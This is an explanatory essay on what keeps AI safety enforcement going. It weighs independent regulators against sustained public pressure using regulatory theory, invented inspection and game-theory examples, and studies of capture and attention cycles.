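# Independent Regulators and Public Pressure: What Keeps AI Safety Enforcement Going

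## What it means for safety enforcement to last

AI safety enforcement means checking whether the companies that build AI systems keep their safety promises and obey safety law, and imposing consequences when they do not. Many of these promises are in frontier safety frameworks, documents in which a developer of the most capable AI models says which dangers it will test for and what it will do if it finds them. Twelve developers published such frameworks after the AI Seoul Summit of 2024, and governments have since begun to attach legal duties to them. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) describes two sets of these duties. Signatories of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must maintain a framework and send each update to the EU's AI Office. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires large developers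 to publish theirs.

AI safety promises and laws are usually made when many people are paying attention, and that attention later fades. A permanent regulator, shielded from day-to-day politics, might keep inspecting and fining companies because that is its job. Or voters, journalists and campaigners might keep up the pressure, so that officials and companies are worse off if they neglect safety. Which of these does more to make enforcement last is an empirical question, and answering it requires some agreement on what "lasting" means and what to count.

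### The terms, in a restaurant kitchen

A safety commitment is a stated duty to test, limit, secure, report on or stop an AI system, whether a company takes it on voluntarily or a law imposes it. Zhu treats any statement in which a developer binds itself to a practice as a commitment, with wording that ranges from "must" to "may". The framework versions that Zhu uses as starting points for comparison contain between 17 and 73 commitments each.

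Enforcement means checking whether a company keeps its commitment and imposing a consequence if it does not. A food inspector enforces a rule about keeping chicken cold by putting a thermometer in the refrigerator and fining the owner or closing the kitchen if the reading is too high.

An independent regulator is a public body with its own legal powers, and ministers or a president cannot direct its individual decisions. Its formal independence consists of the protections in its statute. In *The independence of regulatory authorities*, Gilardi and Maggetti (2010) score these protections on criteria including the length of the head's term, who can appoint and dismiss the head, whether politicians can overturn decisions, and where the budget comes from. A city's chief food inspector has formal independence if she serves a fixed six-year term and the mayor can dismiss her only for misconduct.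 She shows actual independence when she closes the mayor's favourite restaurant for storing chicken too warm, or when she refuses the owner's offer of a well-paid job. Gilardi and Maggetti count distance from the industry, as well as from politicians, as part of actual independence, and assess it using indicators such as how often staff move between the regulator and the firms.

A regulator's formal independence is a poor guide to its independence in practice. Gilardi and Maggetti found that, across 16 European regulators, each extra point of formal independence was associated with an increase of 0.37 points in actual independence from politicians, but the standard error was 0.43, so the estimate can't be distinguished from zero. Sweden's financial regulator had strong protections on paper and little independence in practice, while Germany's was the other way round. Carrigan and Poole's *Structuring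 Regulators* (2015) accordingly treats independence as a matter of degree. It also reports that many scholars consider a regulator's own source of income more important than protection from dismissal, because a legislature that controls the money can still control the agency.

A regulator is captured when it serves the interests of the firms it regulates instead of the public's. For example, a restaurant owners' association might persuade the inspectorate to announce every visit a week ahead, so that all refrigerators are cold on the day. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) sets a high bar for diagnosing capture: a defensible account of the public interest, a shift in policy away from it, and intent and action by the industry that plausibly caused the shift. An inspectorate that is too poor to visit any restaurants is therefore not captured, even if the food is just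 as unsafe. The book also distinguishes strong capture, where the public would be better off with no regulation or a wholly new regulator, from weak capture, where industry influence reduces the benefit of regulation but doesn't eliminate it, so the regulator may still carry out a useful number of inspections.

Public pressure means demands from voters, campaigners, the press, employees or litigants that make inaction damaging for officials or firms. For example, after a local newspaper prints a photograph of a restaurant's dirty kitchen, bookings fall and councillors start asking why nobody has inspected the place since spring.

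### Four ways a commitment can lapse

*Regulation and its metrics* (Radaelli and Rangoni, 2025) reviews an approach from public policy research that distinguishes two ways officials can dismantle a rule. They can loosen its text, or they can keep the text and reduce the capacity to apply it. Only the first kind of lapse is visible in a commitment's wording. When the wording stays the same, it helps to separate three events: checks stop, penalties stop, or the responsible body loses its powers.

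Weakened text is the easiest lapse to count, but it is also easy to choose a poor measure. Researchers have measured regulation by the number of pages and, a little better, by the number of times "shall" and "must" occur. Neither count would register an edit that Google DeepMind made to its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The older text gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace as an example, while the newer one refers only to "historical rates", a kind of change that can leave every "must" in place. Zhu instead followed each commitment from one version of a framework to the next and recorded whether the developer had kept, strengthened, weakened or removed it, or moved it to another document. Of 306 material changes to existing commitments, 230 (75%) weakened, removed or relocated them. Developers also added 173 new commitments, and including these in the total lowers the share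 to just under half. Language models did much of the coding, and no second person coded the texts independently, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the method.

Checks can stop while the rule stays in force. The OECD's *Regulatory Enforcement and Inspections* (2014), a guide from an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy economies, describes the usual conditions, in which governments cut spending on enforcement while demands for protection of health, safety and the environment rise. One can track enforcement over time by counting inspectors, inspections per year and inspections per regulated company. The last measure matters because if the number of companies doubles and total inspections stay constant, each company is inspected half as often on average. For AI, one could measure the share of promised tests that a developer ran before releasing a model, and the share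 that someone outside the company verified.

Inspectors still visit and record violations after penalties stop. The number of fines is a poor measure of whether enforcement has lasted, since it also falls when companies comply more. Better measures are penalties per recorded violation, the time from finding a violation to penalizing it, and the size of penalties adjusted for inflation. Radaelli and Rangoni point out that governments often shrink a policy by doing nothing, for example by leaving a social benefit unadjusted as prices rise. A maximum fine fixed in dollars loses value in the same way.

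The responsible body can also lose its powers. One can track its budget, the days when it has too few members to act, and its legal powers to make rules, monitor and punish. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), a briefing from the research staff of the US Congress, explains that where a commission needs a quorum, the Senate can leave it unable to act by declining to confirm new members. Congress can also take back an agency's powers or abolish it.

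A regulator can lose its independence while keeping its powers, so the two losses need to be counted separately. In the ruling that prompted the briefing, on 29 June 2026, the US Supreme Court struck down the removal protection of members of the Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer protection and competition authority. It upheld the same protection for governors of the Federal Reserve in a companion case. The Commission can still write rules and sue companies, but the president can now dismiss its members at will. The Congressional Research Service judges that members of dozens of similar bodies are probably in the same position. Texas Standard lists the Consumer Product Safety Commission, which guards against unsafe products, including toys, among those in doubt. The ruling alone does not settle whether toy inspections will fall as a result, so that needs to be measured.

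Readers need to consider the number of checks and the number of violations together. If checks stop, recorded violations fall to zero, and someone who looked only at violations would think every company had started to comply.

### An invented example

The figures that follow are invented and fitted to no data. They serve to show what "lasting" could mean in numbers.

Under regime A, inspectors carry out 41 inspections every year. Under regime B, they carry out 5 a year even when nobody outside is paying attention. Every four years an accident adds 100 to the annual rate, and the addition halves each year as interest fades. Political scientists call a sudden, visible harm of this kind a focusing event.

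After each accident, B adds inspections at a rate that starts at 100 a year and halves annually, which amounts to about 144 extra inspections in all (100 divided by the natural logarithm of 2, which is 0.693). Spread over the four years between accidents, that is 36 a year, or 41 with the baseline, so B has the same long-run average as A. But B's rate is about 112 a year just after an accident, because a little of the response to earlier accidents remains, and it falls to about 12 just before the next. B's rate is below A's for nearly two and a half years of every four.

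In general, write *b* for the baseline, *J* for the jump after an accident, *h* for the time in which the addition halves, and *T* for the years between accidents. Then:

- average rate = *b* + *J* × *h* / (0.693 × *T*)
- lowest rate = *b* + *J* / (2^(*T*/*h*) − 1)

| Invented regime | Average per year | Just after an accident | Just before the next |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: steady | 41 | 41 | 41 |
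| B: accident every 4 years, addition halves yearly | 41 | 112 | 12 |
| B, but an accident every 8 years | 23 | 105 | 5 |
| B, with an agency that makes the addition halve every 2 years | 77 | 138 | 38 |
| B, with a jump of 200 in place of 100 | 77 | 218 | 18 |

If accidents come every eight years, B's average falls to about 23. This is a drawback of enforcement that depends on accidents, because if inspections work and accidents become rarer, the number of inspections falls too.

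Suppose a standing agency takes up the public's demands after each accident and holds on to them, so that the addition halves every two years. With accidents every four years, the average rises to about 77 and the low point to about 38. Without the agency, an outcry twice as loud would produce the same average but a low point of only 18, so the long-run average doesn't show how far the level falls in the quiet years.

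The baseline, the size of the response to an event, and the speed of decay therefore all matter. A study that reports only one number for "enforcement" may be mixing them, and the date of measurement alone can determine the result. For example, inspectors under B make about 82 visits in the first year after an accident, twice as many as under A, but only about 15 in the fourth year.

The example favors A by assuming that its 41 inspections continue every year. A real agency's baseline can drop suddenly if a new government cuts its budget or removes its powers. Gilardi and Maggetti cite Britain's Financial Services Authority, which employed more than 2,500 people and was independent both on paper and in practice. That independence did not guarantee strict enforcement or the agency's survival. Critics blamed the agency for light-touch supervision before the financial crisis, and the government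 then planned to break it up and divide its tasks among other bodies.

### When regulators and the public depend on each other

The agency that slows decay in the table combines the two forces, and there are reasons to expect real agencies to do so too. Carrigan and Poole report the view that a regulator keeps its independence partly because the public regards it as legitimate. If so, the baseline depends on public support. Law can also give public pressure a permanent channel. The US National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 required agencies to analyse the environmental effects of their decisions and let environmental groups sue agencies that failed to. Campaigners could then act years later, even with no accident in the news.

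This entanglement makes cause and effect hard to separate. Central banks are the best-studied independent bodies, and countries with more independent central banks tend to have lower inflation. But some of the research Carrigan and Poole review found that low inflation often came before independence, and other work traced a bank's actual independence to a financial sector that disliked inflation. A strong constituency may produce both the independent body and the good result. Theorists see an independent regulator as a credible commitment, a promise people believe because breaking it would be difficult or damaging to whoever made it. But a public that cares enough to constrain its politicians this way might have gotten much of the same enforcement without an independent regulator.

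A regulator can also weaken the public pressure that ought to keep it honest, by appearing to meet the demand for supervision. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railroad president against seeking repeal of the law behind the Interstate Commerce Commission, the first national railroad regulator. He wrote that the commission satisfied the "popular clamor" for supervision while the supervision was "almost entirely nominal", and that it would lean further towards the railroads as it aged. Carpenter and Moss caution that the letter is one interested party's prediction, not direct evidence of what the commission did. Gilardi and Maggetti find that older agencies tend to be more independent of politicians. Olney's prediction and this finding could both be right, since an agency may grow more independent of politicians and closer to the industry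 as it ages.

AI rules are too new to show how quickly added enforcement fades. In early October 2026, California's law had been in force for about nine months. If it had begun with the hypothetical jump of 100 extra inspections, 59 of them would remain after nine months if the addition halved every year, and 77 if it halved every two years. Ordinary variation in the counts could easily hide that difference. After four years, 6 or 25 would remain. Measuring the decline requires an event followed by several quiet years, and older fields of regulation such as food, workplace safety and finance have had many such periods.

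Their evidence applies only partly to AI. Kitchen inspections change little from year to year, but tests of AI models change as the models do, and developers write and rewrite many of their own commitments. The regulators' purposes also differ. Gilardi and Maggetti find that the regulators with the strongest formal protections oversee utilities and, to a lesser extent, other economic sectors, where governments want to reassure investors that the rules will hold. Regulators of food safety, medicines and the environment, whose work is closer to AI safety, have had weaker protections.

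## The theory of independent regulators as a way to keep promises

Governments want to reassure investors because investors have good reason to doubt them. Economists call this problem time inconsistency, which means that the best policy to announce in advance may no longer be the best one to carry out later. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) illustrates it with a flood plain. The government would prefer that nobody built there, and it could announce that it will never pay for dams. But once people live on the plain, protecting them is the better policy, so the government builds the dams. People build houses there despite the announcement because they foresee this.

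The policymakers in this story are well-meaning and competent. Kydland and Prescott argue for limiting their discretion, but the reason is "not that they are stupid or evil". The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004), written for the award of their Nobel prize, stresses that the problem arises even when the government wants exactly what its citizens want and nothing unforeseen happens. It comes from the order of events. In simplified form, the full effect of a later policy on welfare has two parts:

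- the effect of the policy once people have made their choices, plus
- the effect that expecting the policy had on those choices, multiplied by what the choices do to welfare.

A government that decides after people have chosen where to build ignores how their expectations of its decision affected that choice. It can weigh all the future consequences correctly and still end up with houses on the flood plain.

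### A game between a firm and an enforcer

The same thing can happen with a safety rule, as in this example with invented numbers. A developer must finish a set of safety tests before it releases a model, and skipping them saves it 3. If it skips them, an enforcer either relents or punishes it, and the developer loses 8 if punished. An untested model does an expected harm of 6 to the public. Punishing includes withdrawing the model until the tests are done, which cuts the expected harm to 3. But punishing also causes a short-term loss of 5, because customers lose a service and the minister faces a court case and angry employers.

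| What happens | Firm | Government | Enforcer who counts the short-term cost at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm tests | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Firm skips, enforcer relents | 3 | −6 | −6 |
| Firm skips, enforcer punishes | −5 | −8 | −5 |

If the government enforces the rules itself, it relents once the firm has skipped the tests, because relenting gives it −6 and enforcing gives it −8. The firm foresees this, skips the tests and gains 3. If the firm had believed the government's threat, the government would have got 0.

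Suppose the government hands the decision to someone who counts the short-term cost at only 40%. This enforcer would punish, because they prefer −5 to −6, so the firm tests its model and no punishment is needed. The government gains 6 by its own reckoning, even though it has appointed someone who would make what it considers the wrong decision if a case arose. Any weight below 60% gives the same result.

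The firm complies if it puts the chance of punishment, *q*, above 0.375, because its expected payoff from skipping the test, 3 − 8*q*, is then negative. If 2 in 100 firms still miss a test by mistake, the enforcer punishes those two, and the average loss to the public, as the government counts it, is 0.16 per firm instead of 6.

The same arithmetic applies to detection. If an enforcer punishes every violation it finds but checks only a third of releases, the firm's expected gain from skipping is about 0.33. A determined regulator with too few inspectors therefore fails in this game, just as a weak-willed government does.

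A government may not need an independent body to make its threats believable, because it meets the same firms year after year and one harsh punishment might convince all of them that it will punish again. In the example, punishing leaves the government 2 worse off now but could leave it 6 better off in every later year. A government that valued each year at more than a quarter of the year before would then punish without an independent body. So the case for delegation depends on politicians having short horizons, or on firms doubting that the next government will keep up this one's reputation.

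### Two reasons to give power away

The political scientist Giandomenico Majone thinks elected politicians do have short horizons. In *The Credibility Crisis of Community Regulation* (2000), he points out that democracy is government for a limited time. A new majority may legitimately undo what the old one did, so politicians have no way to commit themselves to long-term policies. His remedy comes from the economist Kenneth Rogoff, who proposed in 1985 that a government hand monetary policy to a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the government does. Majone extends the idea to regulation, including environmental and consumer protection. He argues that governments usually choose agency heads partly for their commitment to the agency's cause, so the heads tend to care more about its legal aims than the government or the typical voter does. These agency heads correspond to the enforcer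 in the right-hand column of the table.

The argument depends heavily on that claim about appointments, since a government can also appoint someone who cares less. Majone describes another source of resolve that doesn't require an unusually committed appointee. The national representatives on the scientific committees of the EU's medicines agency became more independent of their governments after the agency opened in the 1990s. They wanted an international reputation for good science, and their governments' views didn't help them earn it.

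He contrasts this with EU competition cases, where all the European commissioners vote on the final decision. In January 1994 they allowed three tube makers to merge, against the competition commissioner's recommendation. Commissioners for industry or social policy often had other priorities, and several had national careers to return to.

Terry Moe, an American political scientist quoted in Gilardi's *The Same, But Different* (2007), gives a separate reason for insulating an agency. A future majority can lawfully destroy whatever today's majority creates, without compensation. Those in power can protect their programmes by putting them out of political reach, but Moe writes that "they will be reducing their own opportunities as well". This reason does not depend on time inconsistency, because a government whose own wishes never changed would still insulate an agency if it feared its opponents'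 wishes. The argument fits one account of British telephone privatisation, in which Margaret Thatcher's Conservatives wanted independent regulators partly so that a Labour government could not take them over.

Whether the bargain is worth making depends on how soon a party expects to return to office. A party that will be out for a long time mostly binds its opponents through insulation, while one that will be back within a few years mostly binds itself. In Rui de Figueiredo's formal model of this tradeoff, electorally weak groups that happen to hold power are the most likely to choose insulation. He then found a pattern of this kind in US states, where conservative legislators proposed giving governors a veto over single budget items when their own electoral prospects were poor.

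In Majone's theory, the government wants its agency to succeed, but in Moe's account, the agency may come out of a fight among people who disagree about whether it should. Such an agency can be hard to abolish and still be bad at its job. In *The politics of bureaucratic structure*, Moe describes the design of the US Consumer Product Safety Commission as "a means of political attack and defense". He also describes how labour unions, fearing future governments, burdened the workplace safety agency with awkward provisions meant to force it to act.

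### Gilardi's index and what it explains

Fabrizio Gilardi tested Majone's argument on 33 regulators in seven countries in *Policy credibility and delegation to independent regulatory agencies* (2002). In *The Formal Independence of Regulators* (2005), he tested both arguments on 106 regulators in 17 West European countries, covering seven sectors: telecommunications, electricity, financial markets, competition, medicines, food safety and the environment. He asked agency officials factual questions about their statutes and scored the answers from 0 to 1 under five equally weighted headings: the agency head, the board, relations with government and parliament, money and organisation, and regulatory powers. For example, a term of more than eight years for the agency head scores 1, and a four-year term scores 0.4. The average regulator scored 0.41 and the highest 0.83. About a fifth scored 0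 because a ministry did the regulating itself.

Gilardi and Maggetti call this coding "to some extent arbitrary". If the items under a heading count equally, a law letting ministers dismiss an agency's head at will, where before they needed a reason unrelated to policy, would lower the agency's score by about 0.02. Requiring the agency to send an annual report to the government and to parliament, purely for information, would lower it by about 0.03, though few regulators would consider the report the bigger threat. Funding from fees on the regulated firms also raises the score, which makes sense if the concern is political interference but less sense if it is capture by those firms.

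The results fit both theories, with reservations. In Gilardi's simplest model, utilities regulators score 0.32 points higher than regulators of medicines, food and the environment, and finance and competition regulators score 0.22 points higher than that same group. Majone's argument predicts this order, because investments in utilities are the hardest to take back. But Sweden's medicines regulator scored 0.69, while Spain's electricity regulator scored only 0.44.

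To test Moe's argument, Gilardi measured the risk that a government with different preferences would replace the one in office. Austria had the lowest risk, at 0.03, and France the highest, at 0.57. His coefficients imply that a regulator's independence rises by about 0.25 as the risk increases from Austria's level to near 0.39, then falls by about 0.06 as the risk increases to France's level. This drop would make sense if parties that often lose office but quickly return see less reason to bind themselves. However, Gilardi had to use each country's average risk from 1960 to 2000 rather than the risk when it founded its agency.

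French data give Moe less support. In *Why Do Governments Delegate Authority to Quasi-Autonomous Agencies?*, Elgie counted 31 independent authorities created since 1958, only six of them in the year before a scheduled parliamentary election. With five-year terms, chance alone would produce about six. The test is rough, because a government can foresee defeat more than a year ahead.

All of this concerns why governments grant independence. Gilardi says his data cannot show whether independence makes promises more believable, let alone whether it improves results.

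### When laws are hard to change

Some countries can make believable promises without an independent regulator. Political scientists use the term "veto players" for the people or bodies that must agree to a policy change, such as the parties in a coalition or a second chamber of parliament. Where there are many veto players, a promise written into law is already hard to reverse, so the government gains less by delegating. Gilardi's coefficients imply that, other things equal, a regulator in the country with the most veto players scores about 0.2 lower for independence than one in the country with the fewest. The effect loses statistical significance with one of the three measures of veto players that he combined.

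Scholars of central banks had argued the reverse. In their view, delegation is worthless if a government can easily revoke it, so independence needs many veto players to protect it. In Gilardi's later comparison, central banks fitted that pattern before the Maastricht Treaty pushed European governments towards a common standard, but regulators tended to be more independent where there were fewer veto players. Gilardi calls this a puzzle and does not claim to have solved it.

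For safety, veto players are at best a partial substitute for an independent regulator. They protect the text of a law, but a government can drop a case or leave inspectors' posts unfilled without the consent of a second chamber. Veto players can also block a stricter law after an accident shows it is needed. *Veto Players and Policy Trade Offs* (2010) argues that some countries may be better than others at both sustaining and adapting their policies, contrary to the common view that a country must choose between the two. Being able to do both matters for AI, because a rule that nobody could revise would soon cover the wrong tests.

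Other mechanisms can do part of an independent regulator's job. Kydland and Prescott suggested that Congress pass simple economic rules that take effect only after two years, which would make it nearly impossible to adjust policy to the needs of the moment. Bo shows in *Supermajority voting rules* that a committee that needs more than a bare majority to act can commit itself to a policy and still respond to surprises. Majone notes that private individuals can enforce much of EU law in their own national courts, whose rulings governments are unlikely to disobey. Private enforcement suits safety best, because a citizen's lawsuit can go ahead even when the government would rather drop the matter.

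### Turning the argument round for safety

In the standard utilities case, a company spends heavily on a power grid because the government has promised friendly rules. Once the cables are in the ground, the company can't move them elsewhere, and the government is tempted to raise the company's taxes. The company therefore needs protection from a government that becomes stricter, whereas the risk for AI safety is that the government becomes laxer. Only some of the theory still holds in that case.

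Time inconsistency also arises in regulation. The government in the flood plain example relents, just as the government in the game does. Money and Banking's *Time Consistency* includes prudential regulation, the rules meant to keep banks from failing, among its main examples. The assumption of foresight probably holds for AI too, since a handful of large developers with legal and policy staff can study a regulator closely.

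In utilities, too, some companies wanted a regulator who would be tough on a powerful firm. When European governments opened telephone markets, new companies worried that politicians would go easy on the former state monopoly. AI safety needs much the same kind of regulator. But the new telephone companies knew exactly what they stood to lose and could refuse to invest, whereas the people an untested AI model might harm usually don't know they are the ones at risk.

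This difference weakens the government's motive for delegating. If investors don't believe a government, they stay away, and the government soon notices. If firms don't believe a safety regulator, they release their products as usual, and the harm may come years later or not at all. Gilardi concludes that the pressure to be credible is weaker where the aim is to protect consumers, while Majone treats the problem as common to all regulation. Both may be right, because safety promises can be as hard to keep as promises to investors even if governments feel less need to do anything about it.

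In the 1990s, after the epidemic of BSE, or mad cow disease, the European Parliament raised concerns that member states had used their seats on EU committees to protect national economic interests at the expense of health. An independent regulator should prevent that kind of laxity. Yet the European Commission's 2000 proposal for a food authority gave it scientific and advisory tasks but no regulatory powers.

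The outcome was different for medicines, partly because of the industry's interests. National regulators had routinely objected to one another's approvals of new drugs, and many people blamed the resulting delays for the European industry's loss of competitiveness. The EU responded by creating a central agency and a single procedure. Unilever's co-chairman later asked for a strong food agency, partly to win back consumers' confidence. A safety regulator may gain independence more easily where customers' trust in its approval helps firms sell more.

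Majone also argued that credibility matters most where governments cannot use force, such as in attracting foreign investment. Safety regulators need credibility too, even though a government can compel a company within its territory to test a product, because the firm in the game doubts that the government will carry out its threat to punish.

The theory's most serious weakness is that rules against interference can protect a regulator's decisions but don't provide the resources to make them. A regulator can keep many promises to investors by leaving the rules alone, but a safety regulator has to act to keep its promise. It needs inspectors, technical staff and money for court cases.

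A fixed term also protects a lax agency head from a government that wants stricter enforcement, so Majone's remedy works only if the people making the appointments want someone who cares about safety. Moe's argument applies whichever way policy might move. A majority that wants little testing of AI models has as much reason to insulate a weak agency from later majorities as one that wants thorough testing has to insulate a strong agency. In the United States, this year's ruling on removal protection has taken away one of the usual ways to insulate either kind of agency.

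Elected governments sometimes favour stricter rules over more lenient ones. Majone begins with the French and German governments, which refused to accept the Commission's decision to lift the ban on British beef exports. After a food scare, politicians who answered to frightened voters held out for stricter rules than the Commission, which was supposed to stand above politics.

### The democratic objection

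Insulating a regulator from politicians also makes it less answerable to voters. If a majority elects a government that promises lighter regulation of AI, an agency that carries on as before is working against the election result. Voigt, in *Non-Majoritarian Institutions*, reports a stronger charge, that such bodies replace democracy with rule by experts and, according to a number of political scientists, strengthen populists. Gilardi acknowledges that independence reduces democratic legitimacy, and he thinks this is acceptable only if independent agencies regulate better.

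Majone replies that independent agencies can be required to explain their decisions. He points to the US Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which requires agencies to announce a proposed rule, take comments and state the basis for the final version. Courts can strike down arbitrary rules. Politicians get early warning of what an agency intends, and they still write its statute and appoint its leaders. He considers these procedures a useful supplement to direct oversight, because a public investigation of an agency also embarrasses the politicians who created it.

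Such procedures can help a commitment last. If the law requires an agency to hear environmental or consumer groups before it decides, those groups keep that right to be heard long after the coalition that passed the law has broken up. But the American duties that Majone describes mainly concern the rules an agency makes. An agency that quietly stops inspecting may publish nothing for anyone to comment on. For safety, the duty to give reasons would have to cover decisions not to act, such as closing a case without a penalty.

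Majone thinks elected politicians should be able to overrule agencies, because agencies have no special skill in settling conflicts of values. But politicians should have to do it openly and lose substantial political support when they do. In the game, the government's payoff is only 2 higher when it relents than when it punishes. If the law let ministers spare a firm only by signing a public order, and the support they lost by signing it was worth more than 2 to them, they would let the punishment stand. They would lose that support only if enough people noticed the order and cared about it.

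## The theory of public attention as the force behind enforcement

Some scholars think public attention affects enforcement more than anything in a regulator's statute. Politicians decide how much money and power an agency has, and they support it when voters reward them for doing so. When voters lose interest, the regulated firms may be the only ones still offering politicians a reward, even if the agency's head has a fixed term.

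### Agencies that outlive their supporters

Marver Bernstein, a political scientist at Princeton, gave this argument its best-known form in *Regulating Business by Independent Commission* (1955). He described a life cycle with four phases: gestation, youth, maturity and old age. During gestation, people harmed by an industry organise and eventually win a law. In its youth the agency is keen but inexperienced, and the firms' lawyers contest much of what it does, while its supporters believe they have won and move on to other causes. In maturity the agency has few defenders left, so it avoids fights and comes to see its job as keeping the industry healthy. In old age it mostly protects existing arrangements, until a scandal starts the process again.

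Weingast (1978), in *A Representative Legislature and Regulatory Agency Capture*, compared this account with a rival one, in which an industry wants regulation from the start because regulation protects its firms from competition. The economist George Stigler had supported the rival account with the record of the Interstate Commerce Commission, which in the 1920s and 1930s shielded the carriers it regulated from new trucking firms. But both accounts predict that an agency will end up serving the industry, so evidence from some forty years after the agency's creation doesn't show which is right.

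In Weingast's own model, the decline can reverse because legislators respond to whoever affects their chances of re-election. An agency serves consumers while many of them vote on the issue, shifts towards the industry when they stop, and shifts back if they start again. Weingast tested this on the budgets of the regulators of consumer products, workplace safety, trade practices, food and drugs, and nuclear power, arguing that an agency needs more money to serve scattered consumers than to serve an organised industry. His model did better than the other theories in four of the five fields, and no theory explained the Food and Drug Administration. Weingast calls the results tentative, and his figures for the Consumer Product Safety Commission cover only three budget years, which is too short to show a cycle.

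Age alone does not seem to cause the decline. Meier and Plumlee (1978), in *Regulatory Administration and Organizational Rigidity*, followed eight regulators over their whole lifetimes. As the agencies aged, they did not necessarily lose political support, nor did they become more captured or more rigid. This counts against a fixed life cycle, but less against Weingast's explanation that agencies decline when voters lose interest, which can happen at any age.

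Bernstein's later article, *The Regulatory Process*, criticised the habit of treating regulation as an "honorable escape from politics". He thought an agency needed political leaders to protect it, and he noted that recent presidents had given little thought to whom they appointed to independent commissions. This is a problem for Majone's remedy, which depends on committed appointees. Bernstein was surprisingly unworried about safety, however, because he believed that no firm wants to build an unsafe reactor or sell an unsafe vaccine, so the firm's interest and the agency's tend to coincide. AI developers don't want a disaster either, but the developer in the earlier game still gains 3 by skipping its tests.

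The life cycle implies that enforcement starts high, then declines over years, as supporters leave, towards a baseline the industry can accept. Weingast adds that renewed interest can raise it again.

### How firms win when few people are watching

Pepper Culpepper's *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) describes what happens once the public stops paying attention. He studied the rules on hostile takeovers in France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands. Many people can lose their jobs in a takeover, but few voters follow these rules, and organised managers largely got the ones they wanted. Culpepper argues that legislators deferred to managers because managers knew the subject better, and he gives little weight to campaign donations. Managers had a harder time on executive pay, which angered voters, because politicians could gain support by opposing them.

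AI safety enforcement depends on many rules that the public rarely notices. Few voters will read the definition of a reportable incident, and developers employ many of the people who understand what that definition would leave out. If Culpepper's argument is right, the response will be strong while an issue is in the news, then quickly return to a level that firms find acceptable. The argument explains when business is likely to lose, but even then, an angry public could force through a rule that makes nobody safer.

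### Patrols and alarms

People who aren't watching may still be able to complain when something goes wrong. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) distinguishes two ways for a legislature to supervise its agencies. In a "police patrol", legislators or their staff check a sample of an agency's work for failures. With a "fire alarm", the legislature sets up procedures that let citizens and organised groups examine the agency's decisions, object to them and seek a remedy.

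McCubbins and Schwartz argue that Congress has good reasons to prefer alarms to patrols. A patrol spends much of its time on decisions nobody objects to, and it misses any violation outside its sample. An alarm brings in the cases voters care about, and people outside Congress do most of the searching. Congress may therefore still control its agencies even if it rarely inspects them. The same reasoning applies to an agency that waits for complaints about firms instead of inspecting them.

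But someone has to notice the violation, someone has to complain, and an official has to act. Hall and Miler (2008) observe that scholars knew far less about the last step, in which individual legislators decide whether to intervene, than about the procedures for raising the alarm. Suppose each step happens 70% of the time. The chance of punishment is then 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%. The developer in the earlier game runs its tests only if it expects at least a 37.5% chance of punishment, so it would skip them.

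Alarms also work better for some harms than for others. A diner with food poisoning knows that something went wrong. If a developer runs only half the tests it promised on whether a model could help someone make a weapon, outsiders may notice nothing wrong. Somebody inside the company has to speak up, or the law has to require the company to publish enough detail for outsiders to notice the missing tests.

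Congress seems to oversee agencies even when no one has raised an alarm. Selin (2023), in *Keeping tabs on the executive*, found that Congress oversees the executive branch much more often, and in more ways, than scholars had thought. Feinstein, in *Congress in the Administrative State*, concludes that this oversight significantly affects what agencies do.

In a pure alarm system, where complaints trigger enforcement, regulators would do little without complaints but respond strongly to them. The right to complain remains after news coverage fades, so whether enforcement then declined would depend mostly on whether the groups that use that right stay organised.

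### An organised public for AI rules

Some advocates of AI regulation have turned these ideas into a strategy. Experts would draft the safeguards, and an organised public would keep them in force by ensuring that politicians who repealed them lost more votes than the industry's money could win back. This reasoning is close to Culpepper's argument that lobbying works best while policy is technical and few people are paying attention.

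These advocates think human extinction is too remote to move most people to act, so campaigners should begin with concrete harms, such as chatbots that hurt children. Independent tests, incident reports and outside oversight would help against both kinds of danger. Parents who defend these measures for their children's sake would also be preserving protections against larger risks. The main precedent is Britain's Online Safety Act, which the government has kept extending despite strong opposition.

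The advocates admit it is unproven that public concern about nearby harms would also sustain enforcement of frontier safety, and there is reason to doubt it. Parents might soon notice if a regulator stopped checking children's chatbots, but they would be much less likely to notice if it kept those checks and stopped testing whether a model can help someone make a pathogen. The regulator could move staff towards visible harms and still keep its budget and popularity. So even if an organised public kept the overall baseline of enforcement high, the baseline for hidden dangers could still be low.

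### Why attention fades

Keeping a public organised between events is difficult. Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, argued that American attention to a domestic problem usually passes through five stages:

1. Conditions are bad, often worse than they will be later, but only some experts and interest groups are alarmed.
2. A dramatic event or something else alerts the public. People are frightened, and also confident that somebody can solve the problem soon.
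3. People gradually realise that a solution would need a lot of money and sacrifices from large groups. Smog, for example, comes partly from cars that millions of people want to keep driving.
4. Interest declines. Some people are discouraged, some find the problem too threatening to think about, and others are bored. By then another problem is usually entering its second stage.
5. Attention stays low, with occasional revivals, but the agencies and programmes that began during the period of alarm usually carry on.

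Downs expected this pattern for problems that hurt a minority, come from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and are no longer exciting. Chatbots that harm a small share of their users meet all three conditions once the story is old. An AI catastrophe fits less well because it could harm almost everyone. But nobody suffers from it until it happens, so people have even less to remind them of the danger.

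Public attention can also end when people agree. Resources' *Public Opinion on the Environment* points out that when Americans agree on an aim, such as cleaning up toxic waste, they tend to let their elected representatives decide how to achieve it. Firms' technical knowledge gives them the greatest advantage in those decisions.

A standing regulator can still exist in the fifth stage. Downs gave the example of the Office of Economic Opportunity, which the government had set up to fight poverty. It still existed in 1972, though with much less money than the task required. But Congress replaced it within the next three years and abolished its successor in 1981.

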